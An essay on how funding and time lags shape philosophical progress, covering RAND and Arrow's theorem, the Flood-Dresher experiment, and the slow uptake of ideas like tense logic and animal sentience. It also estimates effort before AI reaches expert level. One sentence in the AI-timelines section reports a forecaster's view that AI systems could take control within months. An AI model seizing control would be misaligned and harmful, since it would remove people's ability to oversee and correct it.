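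Bergson's defenders objected instead that his function ranks outcomes for one given set of preferences, whereas Arrow's conditions apply to a rule that must handle every possible set. *The death of welfare economics* (Igersheim, 2019) traces the controversy and notes that Arrow insisted from the start that his result was devastating for Bergson's idea. The theorem was clear progress in that it provided a new formal tool and removed an error, but it did not bring agreement about how a society should choose.

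### A hundred rounds for pennies

In January 1950 two RAND mathematicians, Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, tested another new idea. John Nash, then a student at Princeton, had defined an equilibrium as a set of strategies in which no player could do better by changing only their own. Flood and Dresher designed a game in which the equilibrium was bad for both players and asked two people to play it a hundred times. Each player chose between two moves, which people now call cooperating and defecting, and the two could not talk. The payoffs were in cents:

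| Player 1 | Player 2 | Player 1 gets | Player 2 gets | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperates | Cooperates | ½ | 1 | 60 |
| Cooperates | Defects | −1 | 2 | 8 |
| Defects | Cooperates | 1 | −1 | 18 |
| Defects | Defects | 0 | ½ | 14 |

Each player earns more by defecting, whatever the other does, but both earn less if they both defect than if they both cooperate. A few months later, Albert Tucker illustrated the same structure with a story about two prisoners, which gave the prisoner's dilemma its name.

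The last column of the table follows from two pairs of published totals. Stanford's *The Flood-Dresher Experiment* reports that Player 1 cooperated 68 times and Player 2 78 times, and Roth reports that they earned 40 and 65 cents. Only one breakdown of the rounds by outcome fits all four numbers. At equilibrium, Player 1 would have earned nothing and Player 2 50 cents, while constant cooperation would have earned them 50 cents and a dollar. Together they got 55 of the 100 extra cents that constant cooperation offered.

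Player 2 was the first to see the value of cooperating. According to a story that Econlib (2013) reprints, he was a mathematician and Player 1 was the economist Armen Alchian. After about ten rounds they mostly cooperated, but Player 1 sometimes defected because he resented earning only half as much. Player 2 punished him in the next round and wrote an angry comment in his log, such as "He's a shady character". Both cooperated from round 83 to 98. Player 1 defected in round 99, and both defected in the last round.

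If both players had reasoned strictly, they would never have started cooperating. Nobody can retaliate after round 100, so both should defect in that round. Since both know this, they have nothing to lose by defecting in round 99 either, and the same argument applies to every earlier round. Flood and Dresher concluded that people don't generally play equilibrium strategies and tend to split the difference instead. Nash objected that the hundred rounds were a single long game. He pointed out that when a game has no known end, two players are in equilibrium if each cooperates until the other defects and then defects for ever. A hundred rounds is long enough that people might well behave as if the game had no end.

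Flood and Dresher printed Nash's comment but kept to their own interpretation, and one pair of players could not have settled the disagreement. Flood published the experiment for a wider audience in 1958, in *Some Experimental Games*, along with other bargaining tests, including the sale of a used car. He and Dresher had hoped that somebody would find a better theory in which the dilemma disappeared, but nobody did. Their experiment, in which the two players won a total of $1.05, produced a new question precise enough for moral philosophers, economists and biologists to work on together.

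### Which ideas came before the money?

The foundations of decision theory and game theory are older than RAND. In 1926 the Cambridge philosopher Frank Ramsey worked out how to infer a person's beliefs and the strength of their desires from the bets they would accept. Bruno de Finetti, who worked for an Italian insurance company for much of the 1930s, independently showed that someone whose degrees of belief break the laws of probability will accept a set of bets that is certain to lose. Neither had the support of a research programme. John von Neumann proved the main theorem about two-person games in 1928, and he and Oskar Morgenstern published *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* in 1944, two years before RAND started work.

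For social choice, the best comparison is Duncan Black, a Scottish economist working in Britain who studied committees and elections without help from RAND. He found that majority voting gives a consistent ranking if the options lie along a line, such as left to right, and each voter likes an option less the further it is from their favourite. The middle voter's favourite then beats every other option. Arrow had the same idea at Cowles before he went to RAND. He put off writing it up for about a month and then found Black's article in a journal.

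Arrow had also discovered the voting cycle independently, while thinking about shareholders who disagree over an investment. In 1940 he had studied the logic of relations under the logician Alfred Tarski, whose textbook Helmer was translating, and from then on he thought of preferences as rankings. He therefore had nearly everything the theorem required before he came to Santa Monica, where RAND gave him Helmer's question and a summer to answer it.

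Black's example suggests that the theorem would otherwise have taken only a few more years, since two people found his result within months of each other. But Arrow pointed out that Black's result needed no mathematics that Condorcet lacked, and that the logic of rankings had been available since about 1890. "Nobody asked that question", he told Kelly. People who had missed an idea for 160 years could easily have missed it for another twenty. The delay was in noticing the problem, so a funder might have gained nothing by hiring more people to work on problems that economists already recognized.

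RAND's contribution to game theory was larger. Hounshell calls RAND unquestionably the leading centre for the subject between 1946 and 1962. Lloyd Shapley, Richard Bellman and many others did research there, and von Neumann was a regular adviser. L. J. Savage, who also worked with RAND, combined the ideas of de Finetti with those of von Neumann and Morgenstern in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954), which became the standard version of decision theory. The money brought many researchers into game theory, but the ideas they began with were already in von Neumann and Morgenstern's difficult book, which few economists had studied.

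This order of events resembles the German case in Randall Collins's theory, where new kinds of jobs spread a philosophy whose founding works already existed.

### Was RAND really the centre?

The historian S. M. Amadae gives RAND a much larger role. In *Rationalizing Capitalist Democracy* (2003), she argues that rational choice theory, which treats people as consistently pursuing their own preferences, grew out of RAND's attempt to make a science of military decisions. According to the summary of her argument in *A Tale of Two Rationalities* (Foka-Kavalieraki, 2025), the theory helped leaders plan strategy during the Cold War, gave the government new methods for running domestic policy, and provided a philosophical defence of Western democracy against collectivist theories. Arrow's theorem supported that defence because it seemed to show that a society has no collective will for a party or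 a state to carry out.

Foka-Kavalieraki accepts this for the mathematical tradition of Princeton, Cowles and RAND, but objects that it leaves out a second tradition at the University of Chicago. Economists there, such as Milton Friedman and Gary Becker, developed their own account of rational choice and tested it against data on prices, crime and families. They distrusted the abstract models of their neighbours at Cowles. Small private foundations gave them a little money, and the defence agencies that paid for the mathematical work gave them almost none. If rational choice theory also came from Chicago, Amadae's book explains less of the theory's later influence than it appears to.

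The Chicago economists changed their discipline at least as much as RAND did, with far smaller grants. But they had university salaries, so students and endowments paid for their research time, as they do for most philosophers today. Historians also remember Chicago, like RAND, because it succeeded. The comparison shows that a theory can become influential without a rich patron, but not that RAND's patron made no difference.

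The disagreement also matters less than it might seem for judging the effect of money, because both accounts treat the military as the main supporter of the mathematical tradition, and neither shows what its members would have done without that support. Amadae's evidence is stronger on why officials and politicians welcomed the theory than on where the ideas came from. Arrow recalled that his theorem began as a conceptual puzzle, and when he first presented it at the Econometric Society in 1948, one man left the room saying that Arrow was a communist.

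### Why did the money work so well?

RAND had several advantages at once, so it's hard to tell how much each contributed, but Arrow's career offers one clue. At Cowles he was free to work on anything he liked, and by his account he spent a year there "not doing much of anything". He then came up with the theorem in a few weeks at RAND. He had free time in both places, but at RAND the people around him were trying to apply a new theory to an urgent problem and finding that it didn't fit.

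Von Neumann and Morgenstern's book had appeared only four years earlier, so the easy results had not yet been found. Sixty people joining the debate about free will would not have had that advantage.

The Air Force had real decisions to make. Helmer's question arose because his colleagues wanted to apply game theory to the Soviet Union, and he noticed an assumption that pure mathematicians had no reason to examine. But the Air Force did not insist on a useful answer. Nobody seems to have minded when Arrow told it that one of its new methods had a weak foundation.

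That freedom depended partly on bargaining power. In 1962, when Congress wanted the Air Force to spend less on consultants, the Air Force's civilian head tried to restrain RAND. RAND's president, Frank Collbohm, replied that the Air Force could either give RAND what it wanted or close it, and the Air Force gave way. A philosophy institute with one donor could hardly do the same, because no donor depends on philosophers as much as the Air Force depended on RAND.

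The group was also small and drew on several fields. A philosopher asked the question, the economist Kenneth Arrow answered it, and another philosopher was the first to read the answer. The mathematician David Blackwell told Arrow about a theorem on rankings that he needed for a later chapter. Many of these people came only for the summer and kept their university posts, so RAND gained their time without leaving a vacancy elsewhere, much as a teaching buyout does. Arrow's salary at Cowles was $3,200 a year, so three months of his time would have cost $800 at that rate. But RAND also recruited permanent staff, and when Bellman gave up a tenured post at Stanford to join in 1952, Stanford lost part of what RAND gained.

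Finally, RAND circulated results quickly as numbered memoranda, without waiting for a journal. Arrow's memorandum came out two years before his book. Flood and Dresher ran their experiment in the same month that Nash's first short paper on equilibrium appeared. Researchers could then publish in ordinary journals as well, so they did not lose touch with their disciplines. Most of Bellman's roughly 250 unclassified RAND papers up to 1962 appeared in the open literature. A philosopher today can post a draft online just as quickly, so money would add less to this advantage than to the others.

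A working group at the Max Planck Institute for the History of Science also points to the urgency created by the threat of nuclear war. Many RAND researchers believed they were helping to save humanity. Grants cannot directly create that kind of motivation, which attracts able people who could earn more elsewhere.

### What the funding cost

Secrecy kept some results from people who could have used them. George Dantzig's simplex method, a way to find the best plan under many constraints, remained classified until 1951, about four years after he devised it. RAND's nuclear physicists worked under such strict rules that they lost contact with the other departments. Staff also needed security clearance, and Bellman nearly lost his. McKinsey, who had taught game theory to his colleagues at RAND, lost his job in 1951 because he was gay and officials considered that a security risk. He moved to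 Stanford, where he worked on the theory of value with the philosophers Donald Davidson and Patrick Suppes, and died two years later.

The funder's interests also influenced the choice of topics. A standoff between two enemies who might each launch a single nuclear strike resembles the simplest kind of game, in which one of two players' gain is the other's loss. RAND's theorists had much more success with games of this sort than with games in which several players learn, form new groups or share some interests. Charles Hitch, who ran the economics department, said game theory had been "quite disappointing" for RAND's purposes.

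Some of the narrowness shows in how researchers treated fairness. At the 1952 conference in Santa Monica, Nash and three colleagues reported that people in bargaining experiments often agreed on equal shares. They recommended using unequal games in future, so that no solution would be obviously fair. This was sensible for testing their theory, but it treated one of the main subjects of ethics as interference. On the other hand, *Individual and Social Welfare* blames the narrow view of welfare on logical positivism, the philosophy that dismisses claims nobody can test by observation. Logical positivism was popular among economists before the Air Force paid any of them. The Air Force's money also supported one of the theory's best critics, Herbert Simon, who did some of his work at RAND and argued that real people lack the knowledge and calculating power that the theory assumes.

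RAND limited researchers' freedom when their work conflicted with its own interests. In 1963 the economist Ronald Coase wrote a report for RAND proposing that the government auction radio frequencies instead of assigning them. According to Foka-Kavalieraki, RAND suppressed the report, which remained unpublished for about thirty years. RAND's economists were more willing to argue for public spending on research. Richard Nelson in 1959 and Arrow in 1962 wrote classic papers on why private firms invest too little in it. Their argument may well be right, but RAND paid for the work and stood to gain from its conclusion.

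Historians of physics have argued for decades about whether military money distorted science. Paul Forman claimed that the money changed the content of electronics research, and Stuart Leslie extended the argument to the growth of MIT and Stanford. Their critics replied that Leslie had not shown what path science would have taken otherwise, and that the money may just have sped up work already under way. The same objection applies to claims that RAND narrowed philosophy or sped it up.

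### The programmes that people forget

RAND never built the science of warfare that the Air Force was paying for. Its first large study compared more than 400,000 combinations of bombers and bombs and recommended a big fleet of cheap, old-fashioned planes. The study ignored how little nuclear material the country had, and Air Force officers hated it. The next large study, on air defence, also failed. Another RAND department spent years designing a nuclear-powered bomber whose radiation would probably have killed the crew before they reached the target.

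The two big studies ran into what RAND's staff called the specification problem: an analyst has to know what to maximize before working out how. Damage per dollar was easy to calculate, but it was not what anybody ultimately wanted. What to want is a philosophical question, and RAND did not find a general answer even though it had philosophers, money and computers. After 1951 it turned to smaller problems with clearer goals and did much better. RAND's record is therefore good evidence for funding questions that people can put into mathematical form, but not for funding the foundations of ethics.

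Other well-funded programmes of the period produced less. American agencies spent about $20 million on machine translation, partly to read Russian, and RAND took part. In 1966 a committee of the National Academy of Sciences found that machine translation was slower, less accurate and more expensive than human translation, and most of the funding stopped. In 1964 the US Army planned to spend up to $6 million on Project Camelot, in which social scientists would study the causes of revolutions. Chilean academics exposed the project, and the Defense Department cancelled it in 1965, when it had produced almost nothing.

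RAND's imitators are a fairer comparison. Its success led other branches of the military to set up similar institutes. Hounshell names six organizations that followed its model, but judges that none produced as much new knowledge. Most had narrower tasks and started after the easiest results had been found, so their low success rate doesn't prove that RAND was lucky. But a funder who expects one institute in seven to do as well as RAND should count the cost of all seven, because nobody in 1946 could have said which one would.

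## How long does a philosophical idea take to be accepted and used?

Kenneth Arrow took about a year to turn a colleague's question into a circulated proof, but an idea has no effect until other people notice it and do something with it. That usually takes much longer. The uptake lag has three parts:

- the delay before notice, from the first statement of an idea until specialists discuss it widely
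- the delay before acceptance, from then until most specialists rely on it
- the delay before use, from acceptance until the idea changes a law, a technology or people's habits

The delays can overlap, and people sometimes use an idea that many philosophers still reject.

### When do philosophers get the most attention?

Specialists occasionally respond to a new idea quickly, but wide attention tends to come later. Edmund Gettier's paper on knowledge came out in June 1963, and the same journal published a reply before the end of the year.

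Schwitzgebel (2026), in *Age and Fame in Philosophy*, estimated how old philosophers are when their colleagues discuss them most. He took 25 philosophers born between 1900 and 1945 whom the *Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy* cites often, excluding those with common surnames, such as Lewis and Williams. His method, explained in *Discussion Arcs for Topics and Philosophers* (2026), is to search the titles, abstracts and keywords in a large index of philosophy articles for a name or phrase, five years at a time, starting in 1940. He divides the number of hits by the number of articles that contain common words such as "ethics", "mind" or "logic" to correct for the growth of the literature.

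On average, discussion peaks when philosophers are between their early fifties and late sixties. For some of them, it is possible to compare the peak with the date of a famous work:

| Work | Published | Peak discussion of the author or idea | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ayer, *Language, Truth and Logic* | 1936 | late 1950s | about 20 years |
| Popper, *The Logic of Scientific Discovery* | 1959 (in English) | late 1970s | about 20 years |
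| Kuhn, *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* | 1962 | late 1970s | 15–20 years |
| Kripke, *Naming and Necessity* | 1972 | 1970s | under 10 years |
| Nozick, *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* | 1974 | 1970s | under 10 years |
| Putnam's "Twin Earth" | 1975 | 1990s | 15–25 years |

(Twin Earth is an imaginary planet where the liquid that people call water isn't H2O.)

An older analysis, Schwitzgebel (2010), gives a similar gap. It found that 53 influential philosophers born between 1550 and 1919 wrote their most cited work at an average age of 44, though the ages were spread almost evenly from the mid-twenties to the early sixties. If that average also holds for the later group, attention to a philosopher peaks roughly 8 to 24 years after the work that earned it.

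These figures are a better guide to how long an idea takes to be noticed than to how long it takes to be accepted, because an article that attacks Kuhn counts as much as one that relies on him. Acceptance can even reduce discussion, because people stop arguing about an idea or stop naming its author. Daily Nous' *How Old Philosophers Are When Their Influence Peaks* (2026) makes this point about Aristotle, whose ideas have become tools that people use without thinking of him. The measure also leaves out influence outside the profession.

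Discussion of a philosopher's work can grow again after a peak. Discussion of Elizabeth Anscombe's work peaked in the early 1960s, when she was in her early forties, but it has grown steadily in recent decades. Discussion of Michael Dummett peaked twice, about 25 years apart, for different work. The index has few articles from early years, with only 457 in the comparison group for 1940–45 against 33,552 for 2016–20. Schwitzgebel also suspects that longer abstracts in recent decades may have distorted the comparison between generations.

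The choice of philosophers matters more. Everyone in the sample became famous, so it can't show how long an ordinary good idea takes to be accepted. Twelve of the 25 belong to the generation that universities hired during the 1960s boom, including Kripke and Nozick, who both peaked around the age of forty or earlier. If the boom helped them find an audience early, philosophers who enter a stagnant profession may wait longer for one.

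### Tense logic: from free will to computer chips

Arthur Prior, a philosopher from New Zealand, wanted to know whether people can be free if God already knows what they will do. To state the problem exactly, he needed a logic in which sentences could change from false to true as time passed. If p stands for "there is a sea battle", then Fp means that there will be one, Pp that there was one, and Gp that there will always be one. *From Church and Prior to PSL* (Vardi, 2008) reports that Prior's wife remembered him waking her one night in 1953 with the idea. He lectured on it in Oxford in 1955–56 and published it in 1957.

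Twenty years later, the Israeli computer scientist Amir Pnueli used this kind of logic to check programs. Programmers could already prove that a calculation gave the right answer when it finished, but an operating system is not supposed to finish, so they had to state what it should do as it ran. The formula G(request → F grant), for example, means that the system will eventually grant every request. According to a memorial tribute published by the National Academies Press, program verification was widely considered hopeless when Pnueli's 1977 paper appeared.

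The connection between Prior's logic and computing was available ten years earlier. Astarte's *Tense & temporality* quotes a remark in Prior's 1967 book that a logic of separate time steps would suit "the working of a digital computer". Two AI researchers at Stanford linked their own work to Prior's logic in 1969, but people who checked programs took little notice and spent much of the 1970s reinventing parts of it. Pnueli and a colleague built their own version of "eventually" without referring to Prior. Pnueli found the philosophers' work in late 1975 or 1976, when Saul Gorn of the University of Pennsylvania showed him a book by Nicholas Rescher on the logic of commands. That book didn't help, but it led him to a textbook on temporal logic that Rescher had co-written.

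Philosophers gave computer scientists a finished system and a better understanding of its options, but computer scientists would probably have had something like temporal logic by about 1980 even if Prior had never written. Several people were already close to it. Fred Kröger in Munich, for example, proposed a similar logic for programs in 1975, before he knew of Pnueli's work, though he did draw on the literature in logic.

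The rest of the delay had little to do with philosophy. In 1981 and 1982 two groups invented model checking, in which a computer tests whether a formula holds in every state a design can reach. Each additional on-off memory element can double the number of states, so ten more can multiply it by about a thousand. Developing better algorithms took more than a decade. Intel started a pilot project in 1992, and several of its design teams were using model checking by 1995. An industry committee chose a standard language in 2003, and it became a formal international standard in 2005, 48 years after Prior's book. Vardi, who helped design Intel's version, compares the process to building a medieval cathedral that none of the early masons would live to see finished.

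Engineers couldn't use the logic unchanged because it can't express, for instance, the requirement that a signal be on at every second step, whatever happens in between. The announcement of a talk at SPIN 2021, a conference on checking software, describes the basic logic as too weak for industry and the industrial versions as too untidy for theorists. Still, Eisner and Fisman confirm that the two main hardware standards are both based on it.

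Coming from philosophy did not delay the use of Prior's idea, since a mathematician's idea from the same year took about as long. In 1957 Alonzo Church asked how to decide whether a circuit satisfies a logical formula, the problem that model checking solves. Julius Richard Büchi found a method in 1962, but it was far too slow for practical use, and the question received little attention until the early 1980s.

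### Animal suffering: who persuaded Parliament?

In 1789 Jeremy Bentham wrote that how we treat animals should depend on whether they can suffer, not on whether they can reason or talk. Britain passed its first law against cruelty to animals in 1822. *An Act to Prevent the Cruel and Improper Treatment of Cattle* allowed magistrates to punish anyone who wantonly beat or abused a horse, cow, sheep or similar animal.

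The link between Bentham's argument and the law passed 33 years later is weak. Li finds in *The animal cause and its greater traditions* that most of the early campaigners argued from Christianity, saying that a kind God had given people power over animals and that people should imitate his kindness. Clergymen were already making such arguments in the 1770s, before Bentham's book came out. Parliament also rejected several bills between 1800 and 1809, so much of the delay was political.

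Bentham's other arguments reached the law faster. *Jeremy Bentham*, an online profile, reports that by 1843 the historian John Hill Burton had traced 26 legal reforms to them. Frances Power Cobbe waited even less time, about fifteen years. She became concerned about experiments on live animals in the early 1860s and then led a campaign against them. According to *Frances Power Cobbe and the Philosophy of Anti-Vivisection*, she was the main force behind the 1876 law that regulated such experiments.

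An idea can also lose acceptance. Rowan, D'Silva and colleagues (2021), in *Animal sentience*, report that nineteenth-century scientists commonly accepted that animals have feelings. Then behaviourism, the view that psychologists should study only observable behaviour, discouraged research on animal feelings for much of the twentieth century. Such research became respectable again only after 1975.

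Peter Singer published *Animal Liberation* in the same year. A campaign against factory farming was already under way. Ruth Harrison's book *Animal Machines* had appeared in 1964 and led the British government to set up a committee of inquiry, which reported in 1965. The dairy farmer Peter Roberts founded the charity Compassion in World Farming in 1967, and Singer helped at one of its street stalls as a young philosopher in Oxford.

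Rowan and colleagues believe that Singer's book influenced Roberts. In 1984 Roberts took a farm to court for keeping calves in crates too narrow to turn round in. He lost, but the case drew enormous publicity, and a British ban on the crates took effect in 1990. His charity then collected over a million signatures for a petition to recognize animals as sentient beings. A protocol to the European Union's treaty recognized them as sentient in 1997, and a new treaty moved the wording into its main text in 2007.

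Two of the four people who wrote this history have led or worked for Compassion in World Farming, so they may overrate the charity's importance. Still, their account shows that changing the law took much more than Singer's arguments, because the charity also contributed a court case, a petition and years of lobbying. The treaty wording didn't ban any method of farming, and Rowan and colleagues admit that animals are much worse off than in Bentham's day, judging by the number used for food and research. If "use" means better lives for most animals, Bentham's idea has not yet been put to use.

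### The drowning child and the tenth of income

In his 1972 article "Famine, Affluence, and Morality", Singer argued that people in rich countries ought to give to famine relief until giving more would mean sacrificing something of comparable moral importance. He reasoned that anyone who passes a child drowning in a shallow pond ought to wade in, even if it ruins their clothes, and that distance makes no moral difference.

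Schwitzgebel (2025) estimates that almost everyone in mainstream English-language philosophy knows the article, although only 12 entries in the *Stanford Encyclopedia* cite it. But many philosophers think its argument is too demanding, so it is still not generally accepted after more than fifty years.

People began to build organisations on the argument anyway. In 2009, 37 years after the article, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord launched Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least a tenth of their income to effective charities. Singer published a book for general readers, *The Life You Can Save*, in the same year and founded an organisation of the same name in 2013. The charity evaluator GiveWell began earlier, in 2007, but its founders were two hedge-fund employees who wanted to know where to donate, so it is a poor example of a philosophical idea being used.

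The pledge requires much less than Singer's argument does. Ord only had to find people who accepted a milder conclusion and would act on it, not convince philosophers that the strict one was true. A group like this would have cost little to start in 1972, but reaching members without the internet would have been harder, and so would showing them which charities worked.

### A commission with a deadline

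Research ethics seems to have moved much faster. In 1972 the American press revealed that government doctors had studied syphilis for decades by leaving hundreds of black men in Tuskegee, Alabama, untreated. Congress created a national commission in 1974. Its Belmont Report of 1979 set out three principles: respect for persons, which requires consent; beneficence, which requires weighing risks against benefits; and justice in choosing who bears the risks. The health department revised its regulations in 1981, and most federal agencies that pay for research on people adopted a common set of rules in 1991.

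The commission that produced the Belmont Report took five years, but its ideas were much older. The judges at Nuremberg had made voluntary consent a condition of medical experiments in 1947, 32 years before the report. The commission's achievement was to choose among existing ideas and put them into a form that officials could apply. Tom Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted much of the report, was also working on a textbook that spread similar principles among doctors.

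Stephen Toulmin, another philosopher on the staff, later recalled that the commissioners often agreed about particular kinds of research for quite different reasons. They could therefore finish their work without settling which moral theory was true. If Congress had asked them for a theory of justice, they would probably have taken much longer.

### Is philosophy slower than science?

| History | Start | First clear use | Years | Wider use |
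|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tense logic | 1957 | 1977, a method for checking programs | 20 | 2005, international standard |
| Animal suffering | 1789 | 1822, British law | 33 | 1997, protocol to the EU treaty |
| Famine argument | 1972 | 2009, a pledge to give | 37 | – |
| Research ethics | 1974, commission created | 1979, official principles | 5 | 1991, common federal rules |

Economists often put the delay for science at about twenty years. James Adams estimated in 1990 that academic research takes roughly that long to affect productivity in industry. An effect on productivity is closer to wide use than to first use, so it should be compared with the spread of tense logic at Intel in the mid-1990s, nearly forty years after Prior's book. On that basis philosophy looks about half as fast, but one example can't establish a ratio, and the comparison can't be made for ideas used in laws, because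 nobody can measure a law's productivity.

In 2017, Mohammad Ahmadpoor and Benjamin Jones used a better method, which included research that led nowhere. They started with 32 million research articles and traced citations forward to American patents. About 80% of the articles that other researchers had cited at least once were connected to a later patent, usually through a chain of two to four citations. Such a chain doesn't prove that the invention depended on the article. Philosophy needs a similar study that follows arguments into court judgments, official reports and professional codes.

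### Which delays can money shorten?

The delay before an idea is noticed is the cheapest to reduce, because it arises partly from people not having read one another. Karl Popper's book appeared in German in 1934, 25 years before its English translation, so more than forty years passed between its first publication and the peak of discussion. Paying a translator sooner would have cost very little. Prior's remark about computers took ten years to reach the right reader. Paying a few logicians to spend a year among computer scientists in 1967 might have shortened that delay, but probably wouldn't have eliminated it, since interest in programs that never finish was only beginning.

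It is much harder to speed up acceptance with money. A philosopher hired at thirty may keep a post for 35 or 40 years, and some will defend the same position throughout. If a new view won't be accepted until they retire, extra money can pay for younger philosophers but can't make the older ones leave or change their minds. Paying people to agree would make their agreement worthless as evidence. More researchers may find better arguments sooner, which could help.

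Money seems most effective at shortening the delay before an idea is used, especially when someone with power has asked a question. In 2021 the British government commissioned a review of whether octopuses, crabs and lobsters can feel pain. The philosopher Jonathan Birch led the review, which examined over 300 scientific studies. That November, Birch's university, LSE (2021), announced that the government would extend its animal sentience bill to these animals. The bill became law in 2022. LSE says this was the first time British animal welfare law had protected crabs and lobsters, and that the report also contributed to bans on octopus farming in Washington State and California.

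The dates make the influence plausible, although a university has reason to praise its own professor. The government already had a bill and needed to know which animals to include. It had also accepted Bentham's principle that suffering matters, more than 230 years after he wrote it down. Birch thinks it helped that the report openly gave a level of confidence for each conclusion, and LSE (2026) quotes him as saying that this honesty is what makes such reports authoritative. A philosopher who proposed a new theory of why suffering matters in 2021 would have been very unlikely to change the law within a year.

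Suppose an idea takes 5 years to be noticed, 15 more to be accepted and 20 more to be used. Halving the first stage saves two and a half years, while halving the last saves ten. A funder who wants results soon should therefore look for ideas that specialists already accept and pay people to turn them into rules, tools or advice. This uses up the existing stock of ideas, so it can't replace new research indefinitely. It also depends on finding someone who wants to use the work. Congress acted after a scandal, and although a funder can't control when officials become interested, it can have a report ready when they do.

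### Ideas that never arrive

All four histories start from a success and work backwards, which leaves out the ideas that nobody used. A better estimate would take every promising idea from, say, 1957 and record how many had come into use after 20, 40 and 60 years. If more than half were never used, the median delay would not be finite, and an average based on the successes would be badly misleading.

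The choice of histories may also make the typical delay look too long, because short delays may be common but unrecorded. People write about tense logic because it is surprising that a puzzle about God and free will ended up in chip design. Hardly anybody writes a history when an ethicist persuades a hospital to change a consent form the following month.

Some delays are useful. Prior at first assumed that time runs in a single line, but in 1958 Saul Kripke wrote to him suggesting that an undetermined future should branch like a tree. When Pnueli came to the subject almost twenty years later, logicians had worked out both versions, and programmers turned out to need both for different purposes. Behaviourism shows what can happen when an idea is adopted without such a delay. William James argued in 1904 that it was time to discard the notion of consciousness, and by the 1920s John Watson was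 telling psychologists to drop words like "sensation" and "emotion" from their science. Many did, and research on what animals feel was delayed by about half a century.

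## Could doubling the effort matter within ten years?

Tense logic took decades to come into wide use, and people who want philosophy to guide AI development may not have that long. How long they have depends on when AI will match human experts, and two November 2026 forecasts of that date differ by about a decade.

In *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (2026) expects AI to be at least as good as the best human experts in every field by 2030, and perhaps as early as 2027. A few months earlier, he thought superintelligence was most of a decade away. He changed his mind because of the speed of progress in mathematics, which included an AI system solving one of the Millennium Prize problems, famous problems that each carry a million-dollar prize, in 88 hours.

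Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind, expects a longer wait, with a median date of 2040 for full automation. In a debate published by Patel (2026) as *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, he gives about a 20% chance that AI will surpass every human expert before 2029, while his opponent, the forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo, puts it above 50%. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Mowshowitz (2026) reports that the AI researcher Paul Christiano thinks AI systems could take control within six to twelve months, but Mowshowitz also notes that many people remain sceptical.

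Ten years from now is the end of 2036, which falls between Patel's date and Erdil's. AI may also master philosophy later than mathematics. Patel accepts that AI has advanced fastest on problems whose answers people can check, and quotes Toby Ord's remark that there is very little evidence AI can ask powerful questions. But companies and governments will have to decide how to treat AI systems whether or not those systems are good at philosophy.

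### Old questions and young ones

Consider two questions with the same number of people working on them today. Philosophers have already put 100 years of work at today's rate into the old question, but only five into the young one. Under Cotton-Barratt's logarithmic rule, progress depends on how many times the total effort doubles:

progress in doublings = log₂(total effort after ten years / total effort so far)

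| | Old question | Young question |
|---|---|---|
| Effort so far, in years at today's rate | 100 | 5 |
| Total after ten years at today's rate | 110 | 15 |
| Progress, in doublings | 0.14 | 1.58 |
| Total after ten years at twice the rate | 120 | 25 |
| Progress, in doublings | 0.26 | 2.32 |
| Gain from the extra effort | 0.13 | 0.74 |

Doubling the effort increases progress on the old question by 91% and on the young one by only 46%, but the absolute increase is almost six times as large for the young question. Philosophers do ten years' work in five on both questions, but ten years' work on the old question achieves little, so nearly doubling that progress is still a small gain.

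The gain can't exceed one doubling, because twice the effort can produce at most twice the total. The young question gains about three quarters of a doubling within ten years, while the old one would take 200 years to gain as much.

### The wait for new philosophers

These figures assume that the extra people start work immediately, which is impossible if a funder has to train them first. According to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Humanities research doctorate recipients, statistical profile by sex and major field*, people who received American doctorates in philosophy and religious studies in 2024 took a median of 7.0 years to finish after starting their doctoral programme, and their median age was 34.

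Doctoral students do some useful research before they finish, so suppose they start contributing after six years. The funder then gets only four years of extra work within the decade. Total progress falls to 0.19 doublings on the old question and 1.93 on the young one. The gains are 0.05 and 0.34, less than half those from an immediate expansion. Philosophers would do ten years' work in eight years, compared with five if the effort doubled immediately.

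Universities could train philosophers a little faster. Willard and Helfrich (2024), in *Reducing Time to Degree in Philosophy Doctoral Programs*, argue that American doctorates should take five years. They point to Oxford, where students don't have to take courses and finish in three or four years. The philosopher David Wallace replied in a comment that Oxford students usually do a two-year master's degree first, so the whole training takes five or six years. He thinks British programmes are still about a year shorter, partly because students teach less and spend less time getting papers published.

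Money can help doctoral students finish sooner. The University of Notre Dame offers a one-year fellowship to those who finish within five years, and Willard and Helfrich cite a recent book that calls such incentives one of the few methods that seem to work. If new people started contributing after five years instead of six, the gain on the young question would rise from 0.34 to 0.42.

A funder interested in one young question may not need to train anyone, because many recent graduates are still looking for a permanent academic job. If a trained ethicist needs a year of reading before contributing to a new subject, the gain on the young question is still 0.68. Training time matters much more to a funder who wants to double the whole profession, because there are too few trained people for that.

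### Can money persuade people to change topic?

A funder could also ask established philosophers to work on something new. The best evidence on what this costs comes from medicine. The US National Institutes of Health sometimes sets money aside for research on topics it chooses. *The Elasticity of Science* (Myers, 2020) studied which scientists applied for this money and how far the topics were from their earlier work.

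Even small changes of topic were expensive. In an online appendix, Myers describes a scientist who has just tested a Zika vaccine on monkeys. The scientist could next test a dengue vaccine on monkeys, or choose a slightly less similar project and test a vaccine against the monkey relative of HIV. To make the second project as attractive as the first, the funder would have to offer about four times as much grant money. The abstract of an earlier version, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *The elasticity of science* (2018), gives the difference as an extra $1 million a year.

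Philosophers should be cheaper to move to a new topic than laboratory scientists. A biologist who changes topic may need several new pieces of equipment, which often cost more than $100,000 each. But philosophers face the other obstacles that Myers describes, the loss of specialized knowledge and the preference for familiar work. If they also wanted four times the usual amount, a philosopher-year would cost $600,000 instead of $150,000, and a funder would do much better to hire recent graduates.

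Most of that expense comes from trying to get researchers to change topics when they would rather not. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), the money on offer mattered far less to scientists than how close the topic was to their past work. Being among the closest 1% affected their decision to apply about 100 times as much as being at the 80th percentile. So a call for work on the moral status of AI would probably attract people who already study consciousness or animal ethics, and few specialists in free will.

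Researchers who change direction by choice seem to do well. *Become a better you* (2021) covers more than 14,000 scientists, mostly or entirely physicists, and finds that the more they changed direction, the more likely their citations were to rise, while their output did not change. This is only a correlation, and some of them may have moved because they had a good idea or saw that a topic was becoming popular. Still, it suggests that researchers can change subject without losing years of output. Myers also found that more productive scientists took the targeted grants, and their productivity may more than make up for the extra cost.

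### Free will, population ethics and the moral status of AI

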